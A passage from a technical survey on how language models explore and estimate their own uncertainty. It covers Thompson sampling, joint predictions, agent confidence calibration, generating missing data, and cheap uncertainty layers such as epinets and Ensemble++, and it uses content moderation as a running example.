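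In the runs where problems lasted longest, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly, though some of those weeks were so bad that a good manager might have run out too. The two weakest models ran out least often. They seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection, so acting more boldly on a correct belief doesn't always help.

GPT-5.4 thus appears on both sides of the disagreement, which suggests that the task matters more than the age of the model. One case in the chemistry study looks like the older gap. GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as a potentially valuable target for exploration and then left it out. When it mentioned this ligand, it selected it only 41% of the time, compared with 64% to 95% for three of the other models. This pattern is not visible in the average over all plans. A cleaner comparison would give one recent model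 both the UCB test with ten buttons and the search through thousands of recipes.

The studies also give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. It greatly increased the number of buttons that Gemma tried, and reasoning models were the best players of *Little Alchemy 2*. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) also suggests that it may help models explore more actively. In the chemistry study, however, reasoning made the models' choices less novel. The four-button experiment may explain the difference, since reasoning there improved the conclusions models drew from evidence much more than their choice of what to test. A model with ten buttons can find the untried ones by checking the record carefully. But a record of past attempts covers only a tiny part of thousands of possible recipes, and more reasoning about it may keep the model's attention on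 the recipes it has already tried.

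## Estimating what the model does not know

UCB measures its uncertainty about an arm by counting plays, and Thompson sampling uses a posterior. A language model in an unfamiliar situation has neither a reliable count nor an explicit posterior, but it can always make a prediction. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what a model doesn't know from its predictions, though a prediction of the next outcome, however accurate, is not enough.

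### Two coins with the same odds

Suppose a player knows that coin A is fair. Coin B always lands the same way, but the player doesn't know which way and considers both equally likely.

| Coin | Next toss is heads | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coins look identical in the first column, but a single toss of B shows how it will always land, while a toss of A reveals nothing new about A. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar pair of coins to show why this difference matters for decisions. Suppose a player has ten tosses and earns a point for each head. Always tossing A earns 5 points on average. Tossing B first, then staying with B after heads or switching to A after tails, earns an average of 7.25. A player who knows only that both coins have a 1/2 chance of heads has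 no reason to start with B.

The first column is a *marginal prediction*, which covers one outcome. The other columns are a *joint prediction*, which gives a probability to each combination of several outcomes. The joint prediction contains the epistemic uncertainty, and for coins the calculation is short. Let *r* be the coin's unknown chance of heads, and assume that the tosses are independent once *r* is fixed. The probability of heads is then the average of *r*, and the probability of two heads is the average of *r*², so

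$$P(\text{two heads})-P(\text{heads})^2=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The variance of *r* is 0 for coin A and 1/4 for coin B. If every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the variance is 1/12.

We can also see this from how far the prediction would move if the next toss came up heads. It would stay at 1/2 for coin A, jump to 1 for coin B, and rise to 2/3 for the coin with the uniform prior. The two kinds of post that a moderation system rates as 50% likely to be harmful differ in the same way.

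Joint predictions also matter when someone has to choose several things at once. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two of four films to a user who belongs to one of two types. One type is almost certain to enjoy the first film and dislike the second, and the other type has the opposite preferences. The other two films divide the types less. Each of the first two films has a 50% chance of pleasing a random user, while each of the other two has a 62% chance. Picking the films with the best individual odds therefore means recommending the second pair, which leaves a 13.5% chance that the user likes neither. The first pair almost always includes a film the user enjoys.

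Osband and colleagues tested seven ways of training neural networks on small artificial classification problems. All seven predicted single labels about equally well, with accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6%, but their errors in predicting ten labels jointly ranged from 0.95 to 1.38, where 0 is perfect. When the networks chose actions in a bandit problem, their performance closely followed the quality of their joint predictions but did not correlate significantly with the quality of their single predictions.

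### Reading uncertainty from a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities are the measure of its uncertainty that requires the least computation. But a model may spread its probability over many tokens either because it lacks knowledge or because the sentence can be worded in many ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) gives the example of a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and even a model with complete knowledge of the lake would spread its probability over them.

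Stated confidence avoids the problem of wording. The tester asks the model to state the probability that its answer is right, which also works with models whose internal probabilities are not public. But this gives only one number about one outcome, and that number should be 50% for both coins. The tester could also ask, for example, "If the next toss came up heads, what would the chance of heads be after that?" The two answers imply a joint prediction for two tosses, if they are consistent with each other.

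Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. If the question has only one right answer, different answers are a sign that the model doesn't know it, although a model can also make the same mistake every time. If the question is how the next toss will land, about half the answers should be heads for both coins. The method also multiplies the computation by the number of repetitions.

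Probes read a model's internal activity instead of its output. Ahdritz and colleagues wanted a probe that could separate the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary text. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so they used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token and the much larger LLaMA 65B was almost certain, they labelled the token knowable. If both were uncertain, they treated it as unknowable.

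The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random case of one kind gets a higher score than a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Simple probes on the smaller model scored above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles, and above 0.8 when applied to other material such as code. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on tokens where the small model was about equally unsure, so the probes could not have relied on that uncertainty alone.

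The labels are a problem for exploration, though, because "unknowable" means only that a larger model was also unsure. When a new slang term appears, neither model has seen it, so the scheme would label the uncertainty unknowable even though a few trials would help.

Their second method needs no labels and is closer to the coin test. They took a prompt, added one of the model's own candidate answers, and then repeated the prompt. They expected a model that lacked knowledge to treat the candidate as new information and repeat it, and expected the candidate to have less effect when many continuations were reasonable. The test did better than chance but was less accurate than the probes. One likely weakness is that some models copy whatever is in their prompt, as the smallest Gemma model did with repeated buttons.

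### Confidence in tasks with many steps

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that it succeeds 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Most early tests of calibration used single questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that in a long task, calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence that the whole attempt will succeed.

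A marginal prediction gives the chance that one step of a task succeeds, while the chance that the whole task succeeds is a joint prediction, which also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that the model is correctly 95% confident in each. If the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. If one underlying misunderstanding causes all the failures, the task succeeds 95% of the time. If each step fails in a different 5% of attempts, the task never succeeds. Real tasks are even harder to predict from their steps because a model can sometimes repair a mistake.

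Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 software tasks and, after each tool call, asked them to estimate the probability that they would eventually succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better at these estimates than the others.

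In another experiment, each model could accept or decline nine coding contracts in a row. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and it had a 50% chance of being able to do each job. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts despite its failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, which is the right share, even though its stated confidence had fallen only a little. This overconfidence is a different problem from the one in the Gemma bandit test, where the model had the right scores but did not follow them.

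Newer evidence suggests that a model's confidence can be informative at the end of a task but much less informative before then. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on web research and expert-level questions. At the end of a task, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. It usually did better than token probabilities or disagreement among eight attempts, although one measure of disagreement did better on the expert questions. Halfway through a task, no measure available from a single attempt exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

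The researchers attribute this to changes of direction. In one set of web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one phrase such as "let me try a different approach", with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Confidence before the last change of direction had almost no relation to the final result, probably because it referred to a search that the model later abandoned. A low AUROC halfway through therefore doesn't prove that the models were bad at judging themselves. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success at that point, a model that always answered "50%" would be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5.

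Training can improve the early signal, within limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its chance of eventual success at every step of simulated household tasks. The reward was based on 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated chance and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this expression is highest when *c* equals the true chance. The average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

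Hathidara then checked where the improvement came from. From the first step, the trained model's confidence predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The first ability helps someone decide which tasks to give the model, but an exploring agent needs the second to decide when to change course. Part of the results on recorded attempts also had a simpler explanation. In two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained model's confidence.

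In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead train a small separate model on signals from the whole attempt. All of these methods estimate how likely the agent is to succeed, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify which trial the agent would learn the most from.

### Filling in the missing results

In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) get a joint prediction from a model that can predict only one outcome at a time. They treat uncertainty as missing data. For example, a news website's editors are unsure how popular an article will be because most visitors haven't seen it yet. If the editors could see every future click, they would have no need to explore.

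Their method first trains a model on past articles. For each one, the model sees the headline and the clicks so far and learns to predict whether the next visitor will click. When a new set of articles arrives, the website makes a table with a row for each article and a column for each visitor. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fill in the real results so far. Each visitor saw only one article, so most of the table is empty.
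2. Pick an empty cell, get the model's probability of a click, and draw a click or no click at random with that probability.
3. Add the generated result to that article's record, so that it affects the next prediction, and continue until the table is full.
4. Show the next visitor the article with the highest average in the completed table.
5. Record what the visitor does, delete all the generated results and start again.

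Each completed table is one possible version of the truth. The website takes the action that would be best if that version were correct, which is Thompson sampling without an explicit posterior.

#### One success and one failure

We can check that it works on an action with one success and one failure, starting from a uniform prior. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the correct probability that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 2/4, or 1/2. A generated success raises the probability for the next trial to 3/5, and a generated failure lowers it to 2/5. Early results therefore shift the probabilities of later ones, so some generated sequences end up mostly successes and others mostly failures.

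Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence shows that the order of the results makes no difference. A success followed by a failure has probability 1/2 × 2/5, and so does a failure followed by a success. Counting the possible orders then gives the probability of exactly *k* successes in *m* generated results:

$$P(k)=\frac{6(k+1)(m-k+1)}{(m+1)(m+2)(m+3)}$$

With two generated results, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. (Two tosses of a fair coin would give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.) As *m* grows, the distribution of the success rate *x* = *k*/*m* approaches the density 6*x*(1 − *x*), which is Beta(2,2), the exact posterior after one success and one failure. So the average of one long generated sequence is effectively one draw from the posterior. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) argues more generally that generating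 forward amounts to Bayesian inference if the model's joint predictions are *exchangeable*, meaning they don't depend on the order of the results.

Two shortcuts look similar but fail. One is to generate a single result for each action and pick the action with the best result. The other is to generate many results without adding them to the record, so that each comes from the same prediction. The table gives the standard deviation of the resulting estimate of the success rate:

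| Method | After 1 success, 1 failure | After 50 successes, 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| One generated result | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 results, not added to the record | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 500 results, each added to the record | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Exact posterior | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The first shortcut, generating a single result, makes the same mistake as simulating payouts instead of success rates in Thompson sampling, so the learner never stops exploring. The second produces almost the same estimate every time, so it is close to a greedy policy. Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts with the same trained model, and both did badly. They note that several earlier papers had proposed the first.

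### The guarantee and the news test

Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. With *K* actions and *T* rounds, the average regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\big(\ell(\hat p)-\ell(p^*)\big)}$$

The first term is the reward usually lost to exploration with Thompson sampling, and it shrinks as the number of rounds grows. In the second term, ℓ is the model's prediction loss on past data, summed over an action's whole sequence of *T* outcomes. The difference ℓ(*p̂*) − ℓ(*p**) is how much worse the trained model predicts than a perfect one would.

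The result requires rewards between 0 and 1, actions whose results carry no information about one another, and outcomes whose order doesn't matter. It also averages over tasks from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees nothing about a single unusual task. The trained model only has to predict well; it doesn't have to be Bayesian or ignore the order of its data. The proof shows that, on average over tasks, small errors don't compound, even though the model learns from complete past records and then has to work with records that depend on its own choices.

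The second term, however, doesn't shrink with more rounds. If the model wrongly concludes from a headline that an article has almost no chance of being the best, the mistake can last, as it did with the blocked slang posts. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which this penalty persists.

The requirement is also very strict. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the first term is 0.107. To keep the second below 0.05, the trained model's total excess loss over 1,000 predictions must be at most 0.0005 (in natural-log units). The theorem is good evidence that better prediction leads to better exploration, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a real system.

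A more realistic test used about 11,000 articles from a Microsoft news dataset. Each of the 500 simulated tasks had ten articles, with clicks as rewards. A small language model, DistilBERT, read the headlines. The program generated 500 results per article instead of filling the whole table, and this worked about as well.

The versions that used headlines had the lowest regret of all the methods tested, but they improved only modestly on ordinary Thompson sampling, which started from a uniform prior and ignored the headlines. The researchers think this dataset may understate the value of text. On 2,280 articles that the model had not trained on, the model's uncertainty ranges contained the true click rate about as often as they should, while those from an ensemble of 50 networks often missed it.

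The design makes the task easier than it would be for a chat model, because the language model reads only the headline and a fixed function summarises the clicks for the rest of the network. Since the clicks arrive as a summary, their order can't affect the prediction. Generating 500 results for each of ten articles takes 5,000 predictions per visitor, which is manageable for a small network but would take a great deal of computation if a large language model made each one. Cai and colleagues suggest training another network to imitate the resulting choices, so that the system generates results only in advance.

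### Choosing the next question

Sometimes the only goal is to learn, as when a teacher wants to find out what a new student can do. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) train a language model on past students' questions and answers, shuffling the order within each student's record. To choose what to ask a new student, the model simulates possible answers to each question it could ask next and estimates how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the teacher wants to know.

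If *Z* stands for those things and *H* for *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the value of question *x* is its *expected information gain*:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H(Z\mid\text{record})-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(Z\mid\text{record},x,y)\big]$$

The average is over the simulated answers *y*. Suppose the aim is to predict the second toss of each of the two coins. Each second toss starts with one bit of uncertainty. Seeing coin A's first toss does not reduce that uncertainty, so the gain is 0. Seeing coin B's first toss removes it, so the gain is 1 bit. A rule that selects the question with the least certain answer could not choose between the coins.

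For example, a student who wrongly answers a question about dividing decimals may have trouble with division or with decimals. A division question with whole numbers would separate these explanations, but another question about dividing decimals would not. Wang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives they tried in a game of twenty questions, in opinion polling and in student assessment. The method depends on the simulated answers being realistic. If the model is wrong about which skills go together, it will overestimate the value of some questions and miss better ones.

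### Do language models update consistently?

The method assumes that generated results don't change a model's predictions on average, the same condition that the martingale score in the previous section tested with real results. The example with one success and one failure meets this condition, because the prediction moved from 1/2 to 3/5 or 2/5 with equal probability. If a model instead moved to 0.65 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, its average prediction would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, even though it generated the result itself and received no new evidence. Over hundreds of generated results, this drift could easily exceed the uncertainty the method is supposed to measure.

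*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that language models do have this problem. The paper describes a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and wants to decide whether to stop the trial early, so it asks a model to generate the remaining results. The order of the patients is irrelevant, and the generated results add no new evidence. The model's average prediction for a patient should therefore be the same whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

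The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 50 results resembling coin flips in the prompt, most models stayed consistent over 25 generated results; GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 generated results. With data from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short sequences. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank too slowly as they received more data.

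Length matters because small faults accumulate. Cai and colleagues generated 500 results for each article. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each result, it has a 99.3% chance of going wrong at least once in 500.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the order of the data changes models' predictions but argue that researchers should measure how much this reduces accuracy. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 results and compared the next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. With two possible outcomes, the extra loss was only 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, especially with few examples. Averaging predictions over several orders of the same data reduces the loss further.

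This is a good defence of language models as predictors of the next outcome, but it doesn't settle whether they can generate long sequences. As a rough illustration, suppose the 7B model lost 0.020 bits on each of 500 predictions. The total would be 10 bits, or about 6.9 in natural-log units. With ten actions, the second term of the regret limit would be about 5.9. Regret per round cannot exceed 1, so these small errors would add up to a limit that guarantees nothing, although the method might still work in practice.

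A better reply to the objection is to train the model for the task. Cai and colleagues trained on sequences of outcomes and summarised the clicks, and Wang and colleagues shuffled the training records to teach the model to ignore order. Falck and colleagues tested general-purpose models without such training. Their results are a reason to check an ordinary chat model before using it as the generator, but they don't show that the method fails with a model trained for it.

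Neither Falck and colleagues nor Chlon and colleagues tested a model from 2026, and a newer model may do better or worse. The check is simple for anyone who can get a model's probabilities. The tester records the model's prediction for the next result, has the model generate a few hundred results, and repeats this many times. The tester then compares the average prediction at the end with the one at the start.

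## Adding a cheap uncertainty layer to a pretrained model

Generating missing outcomes takes thousands of predictions per decision, which is too many if each one requires running a large language model. A more efficient design runs the large model once and represents the uncertainty in a small layer on top, where a random draw takes almost no computation.

### Features and a last layer

A language model's last hidden layer turns a post into a list of numbers, called *features*. The smallest GPT-2 has 768. Normally one more layer converts the features into probabilities for the next token. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) replaces that layer with a new one that predicts the reward of each action as a weighted sum of the features.

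If the features stay fixed, the posterior for these weights has an exact formula. Suppose the reward *y* equals the weighted sum plus noise with variance 1. Let *x* be the list of features, *μ* the best estimate of the weights, and Σ their *covariance matrix*, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. Each observation changes them as follows:

$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}+x\,x^{\top},\qquad \mu_t=\Sigma_t\big(\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}\mu_{t-1}+x\,y\big)$$

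The variance of the predicted average reward for a post is then *x*ᵀΣ*x*. Suppose there are only two features, one for ordinary insults and one for a new slang term, and both weights start with a variance of 1. After 99 reviewed posts with ordinary insults, the variance for another such post is 0.01. For a post with only the slang term, the variance is still 1, even if the predicted reward is the same. It falls to 0.5 after one slang post is reviewed.

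This only works if the pretrained model's features separate familiar posts from unfamiliar ones. If the slang post gets the same features as an ordinary insult, both will have a variance of 0.01, and the system will treat the slang post as familiar.

For 768 features, Σ has about 590,000 entries, far fewer than the model's 124 million weights. Fine-tuning the pretrained model makes this method harder to use because the features change, so Σ contains sums of features that the model no longer produces. Σ also leaves out any uncertainty about the rest of the network.

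### Ways to draw a random model

Thompson sampling needs a random draw of a plausible model for each decision. Researchers have tried several ways to get one from a neural network.

*Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Developers usually turn it off after training, but leaving it on gives a slightly different model for each decision without extra computation. However, the share stays the same as data arrive, so the variation between these models may not shrink at the right speed.

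The *Laplace approximation* estimates the uncertainty in a model's weights from the curvature of the training loss. The faster the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the fewer values fit well and the less uncertain the weight is. For one weight *w* with a prior variance of 1 and one observation at *x* = 1, the loss is ½*w*² + ½(*y* − *w*)². Its curvature is 2, so the variance is 1/2, which agrees with the exact formula. For all the weights in the smallest GPT-2, the curvature would be a table with 124 million rows and 124 million columns. To reduce computation, one version keeps only the diagonal of that table, and another keeps only the part for the last layer.

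An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained models, with one chosen at random for each decision. An *epinet* is a small extra network that takes the features and a random vector and adds its output to the prediction. A *hypermodel* turns a random vector into weights for another model. The simplest form stores an average set of weights and a few columns of possible changes, then adds a random mixture of the columns to the average. Li and colleagues used this form in HyperAgent, which they first built for reinforcement learning and then attached to GPT-2 to make GPT-HyperAgent.

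| Method | Extra cost with the smallest GPT-2 | Tasks with lower regret than greedy, in the test by Felicioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | None | 2 of 4 |
| Laplace, diagonal | One number per weight (124 million) | 3 of 4 |
| Laplace, last layer | About 590,000 numbers per action | 4 of 4, and the lowest regret each time |
| Epinet | A small network | 4 of 4 |
| Ensemble of full models | Another 124 million weights per member | Not tested |
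| Hypermodel with 8 columns | About 12,000 numbers per action | Not tested |

(The hypermodel figure includes eight fixed random columns that the neural version uses in addition to the eight it trains.)

### What the 2024 comparison found

Felicioni and colleagues turned four sets of comments and reviews into the publish-or-block problem, with the same rewards as in the moderation example. In each round, the model decided whether to publish or block 32 texts, then trained on the results. Each run lasted 100 rounds, or 3,200 texts, and they ran each method 20 times. They updated every weight in GPT-2, including the pretrained ones.

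Last-layer Laplace is the same calculation as the exact linear update above, at least within one batch of 32 texts, so the best-performing method was close to ordinary Bayesian regression on the model's features. It also had the lowest regret when one task was repeated with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

The greedy policy's results varied a lot from run to run. In one plotted run, it got stuck on the worse action, as in the two-arm example, while Thompson sampling stayed more balanced.

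Each method was tuned on one of the four tasks, which may explain why the diagonal version did very well on that task and no better than greedy on the film reviews. The dropout rate was not tuned for the main comparison, so the dropout result may understate how well the method can perform.

### Epinets and the choice of labels

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million weights. Their epinet has two parts, which both take BERT's features and a random vector as input. One part has random weights that never change, so its output varies with the random vector from the start. The other part is trained, and learns to cancel that variation where there are labels. The variation that remains elsewhere is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

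The task was to choose which examples to label. At each step, the system considered 40 unlabelled texts and picked the 4 whose predictions varied most with the random vector. Across eight standard language tasks, it needed on average half as many labels as a carefully tuned BERT that used its whole training set. The gain came from the choice of examples, since the same epinet learned much more slowly when examples were chosen at random.

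They also tried picking the examples whose single predictions were closest to evenly split between the labels. On the largest task, this method never matched the ordinary BERT's performance, because it kept selecting texts that would stay ambiguous even with more labels.

Ensembles and dropout also saved labels, but they took more computation. Comparing ten random draws takes ten runs of BERT with dropout, but only one run of BERT and ten runs of the small network with an epinet.

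This test is easier than a bandit problem in that the system received the correct label for every example it chose, and a bad choice only wasted a label. By contrast, a moderation system that publishes a hateful post to learn from it does some harm.

### How Ensemble++ tracks uncertainty

Li and colleagues later developed GPT-HyperAgent into a method called Ensemble++. In the linear case, both use the same update. They keep the average weights *μ* and a matrix **A** with one row per feature and *M* columns. The aim is for **AA**ᵀ to stay close to Σ. To choose an action, the system draws a random vector *ζ* with *M* entries and acts as if the weights were

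$$\tilde\theta=\mu+\mathbf{A}\zeta$$

If *ζ* has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, these weights have covariance **AA**ᵀ. So if **AA**ᵀ equals Σ and *ζ* is Gaussian, this is exact Thompson sampling. (The full version also widens the draws by a factor that the proof requires.)

After each observation, the system draws another random vector *z*, this time of length 1, and updates **A**:

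$$\mathbf{A}_t=\Sigma_t\big(\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}\mathbf{A}_{t-1}+x\,z^{\top}\big)$$

This is the update for *μ* with random numbers in place of the reward, so each column of **A** is a regression fitted to pure noise. The column stays large when there is little data and shrinks towards zero as more data averages the noise out.

#### One feature, two columns

The smallest useful case has one feature and *M* = 2. Let Σ = 1 and **A** = (0.6, 0.8), so that **AA**ᵀ = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as it should be. An observation at *x* = 1 reduces Σ to 1/2. The new **A** is half the sum of the old **A** and *z*, so the result depends on which *z* the system happens to draw:

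| Random vector *z* | New **A** | New **AA**ᵀ | Correct Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, *z* is at a right angle to the old **A** and the update is exact. In the second, *z* points the same way as **A**, and the system remains as uncertain as it would be with no data. In the third, the two cancel and the system becomes completely certain after one observation, so its next choice will be greedy.

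In general, the new **AA**ᵀ is ½(1 + *c*), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between **A** and *z*. The average of *c* is zero, so the update is right on average for any number of columns *M*. But with two columns, *c* is often close to 1 or −1, whereas with many columns, two random vectors are nearly always close to a right angle, so *c* is typically about 1/√*M* in magnitude.

More data does not remove the error. If the random vectors are independent, the typical error in **AA**ᵀ after many observations at *x* = 1 is √(2/*M*) of the correct value, or 50% with *M* = 8 columns and 10% with *M* = 200.

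#### Mixing the columns or picking one

An ordinary ensemble picks one member at random instead of mixing them. With **A** = (0.7, 0.1), it would pick one column and a random sign, then multiply by √2 to keep the variance at 0.5. The weight could then differ from *μ* only by ±0.99 or ±0.14. If an action looks best only when the weight is at least 1.2 above *μ*, the ensemble will never try it until **A** changes. A Gaussian mix of the two columns gives a weight that high in about 4.5% of draws.

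Li and colleagues use this difference to explain why mixtures explore better than ordinary ensembles of the same size. Their proof requires a minimum chance that a draw is optimistic enough to make the system try a neglected action. For a Gaussian mixture, that chance is at least 8.6% for any ensemble size *M*. If the system picks single columns, the guaranteed minimum is only 1/(2*M*), which shrinks as the ensemble grows.

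### How many columns are enough

With many features, **AA**ᵀ has to be roughly right in every direction, since a post may have any combination of features. It also has to stay right in all *T* rounds. The chance of a large error in one direction in one round falls exponentially with *M*. But the number of test directions needed to cover *d* dimensions grows exponentially with *d*, and the proof needs a finer covering as *T* grows. To keep the overall chance of a large error small, *M* must grow in proportion to *d* log *T*.

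The proof must also account for dependence between the random vectors and the data. If the noise in **A** makes an action look bad, the system avoids that action and so gets no data that would correct the noise. With a single perturbed model, this can cause linear regret, as it can with a greedy policy. Drawing new noise for all past records before every decision would solve the problem, but the system would have to reread its whole history each time. Li and colleagues instead prove that the errors stay small even when earlier noise has influenced later choices.

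Their result is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the variance from **AA**ᵀ stays between half and one and a half times the correct one, in every direction and every round. If every weight starts with a variance of 1, the condition is

$$M\ \ge\ 320\left(d\,\ln\frac{1+48\sqrt{1+T}}{\delta}+\ln(1+T)\right)$$

For 50 features, 1,000 rounds and *δ* = 0.05, this requires about 167,000 columns, even though a matrix with 50 columns can reproduce a 50 × 50 covariance exactly.

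In the experiments, 8 columns were enough to match exact Thompson sampling on linear problems with up to 50 features and 10,000 actions. The guarantee cannot explain this, because with 8 columns and 50 features, **A** gives no uncertainty in 42 independent directions, so the variance can't be within 50% of the correct value everywhere. The system probably only needs a reasonable variance for the available actions, and a random action rarely falls entirely within those 42 directions.

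### What the regret bound adds

The proof then limits the regret. These are the growth rates for a continuous range of actions, without constants:

| Method | Columns or models needed | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | None | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\,\log T$ |
| Ordinary ensemble, 2023 analysis | $d\log T$ | $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Ensemble++ | $d\log T$ | $(d\log T)^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

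The 2023 analysis is by Janz and colleagues. In 2022, Qin and colleagues proved a better regret rate for ordinary ensembles, but only for a fixed list of actions and an average over possible problems. Their result also required a number of models proportional to the number of actions times the number of rounds, which is around ten million models for 10,000 actions and 1,000 rounds. Ensemble++ needs far fewer models than that, and its bound is lower than the 2023 one by a factor of *d* log *T*.

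The bound is not very informative for problems of realistic size. With 50 features and 1,000 rounds, the expression for Ensemble++ is about 200,000, while the worst possible regret is 2,000. Even if the missing constant were 1, the bound would stay above the worst case until around 200 million rounds.

The theorem also covers only rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. In that setting, the Ensemble++ update uses the exact Σ in every round, and a system that has Σ can do exact Thompson sampling by drawing from the posterior with about *d*³ operations. Li and colleagues put their own method at *d*³ log *T* operations, so the approximation saves no computation there. The proof is useful mainly as a check that the noise-tracking idea is sound before someone applies it to networks with no exact Σ.

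### The neural version

For a network whose features change during training, Ensemble++ drops Σ and learns everything by gradient descent. Let *h*(*x*) be the current features, *b* the weights that predict the reward, *θₘ* the trainable weights of column *m*, and *θₘ*⁰ a fixed random set of weights that plays the same role as the fixed part of an epinet. The prediction is

$$f(x,\zeta)=b^{\top}h(x)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\zeta_m\,(\theta_m+\theta_m^{0})^{\top}h(x)$$

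Each decision then goes as follows:

1. Run the network once to get the features, draw *ζ*, and take the action with the highest prediction.
2. Observe the reward *y*, draw a random vector *z*, and store both with the post and the action.
3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on random batches of stored records.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one record is

$$\tfrac12\big(y-b^{\top}h(x)\big)^2+\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(z_m-(\theta_m+\theta_m^{0})^{\top}h(x)\big)^2$$

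The first term fits the reward. The second makes each column fit its own noise, as in the linear version. The system draws *z* once per record and never changes it, which avoids retraining from scratch. Only the reward term can change *h*, so training on the noise doesn't affect the features. Otherwise the network would gradually adapt its features to predict random numbers.

The store of records, or *buffer*, has a fixed size and discards old records when it is full. In tests with 100,000 rounds, a buffer of 10,000 records did almost as well as larger ones. Each gradient step used a batch of 128 records, and the number of steps per decision ranged from 1 on artificial problems to 100 on one real dataset. At 100 steps, each decision involves 12,800 reads from the buffer, no matter how many decisions came before it.

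So the neural version scales in the way a busy platform needs, though no theorem covers it. A small buffer could also cause problems that these tests might not reveal. If a slang term disappears for a few months, the labelled posts containing it will drop out of the buffer, and later training may overwrite what the network learned from them.

Li and colleagues report that Ensemble++ had lower regret on several nonlinear problems than epinets, ordinary ensembles with fixed random parts, and Langevin Monte Carlo, a method that rereads all its data at every step. They ran the ensembles and epinets with the learning rate and batch size they had chosen for Ensemble++, which keeps the comparison simple but may favour Ensemble++.

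### Back to content moderation

In the slang example, the greedy model estimated that a post had a 0.6 chance of being harmless. This was just below the 2/3 needed to make publishing worthwhile, so the model kept blocking posts.

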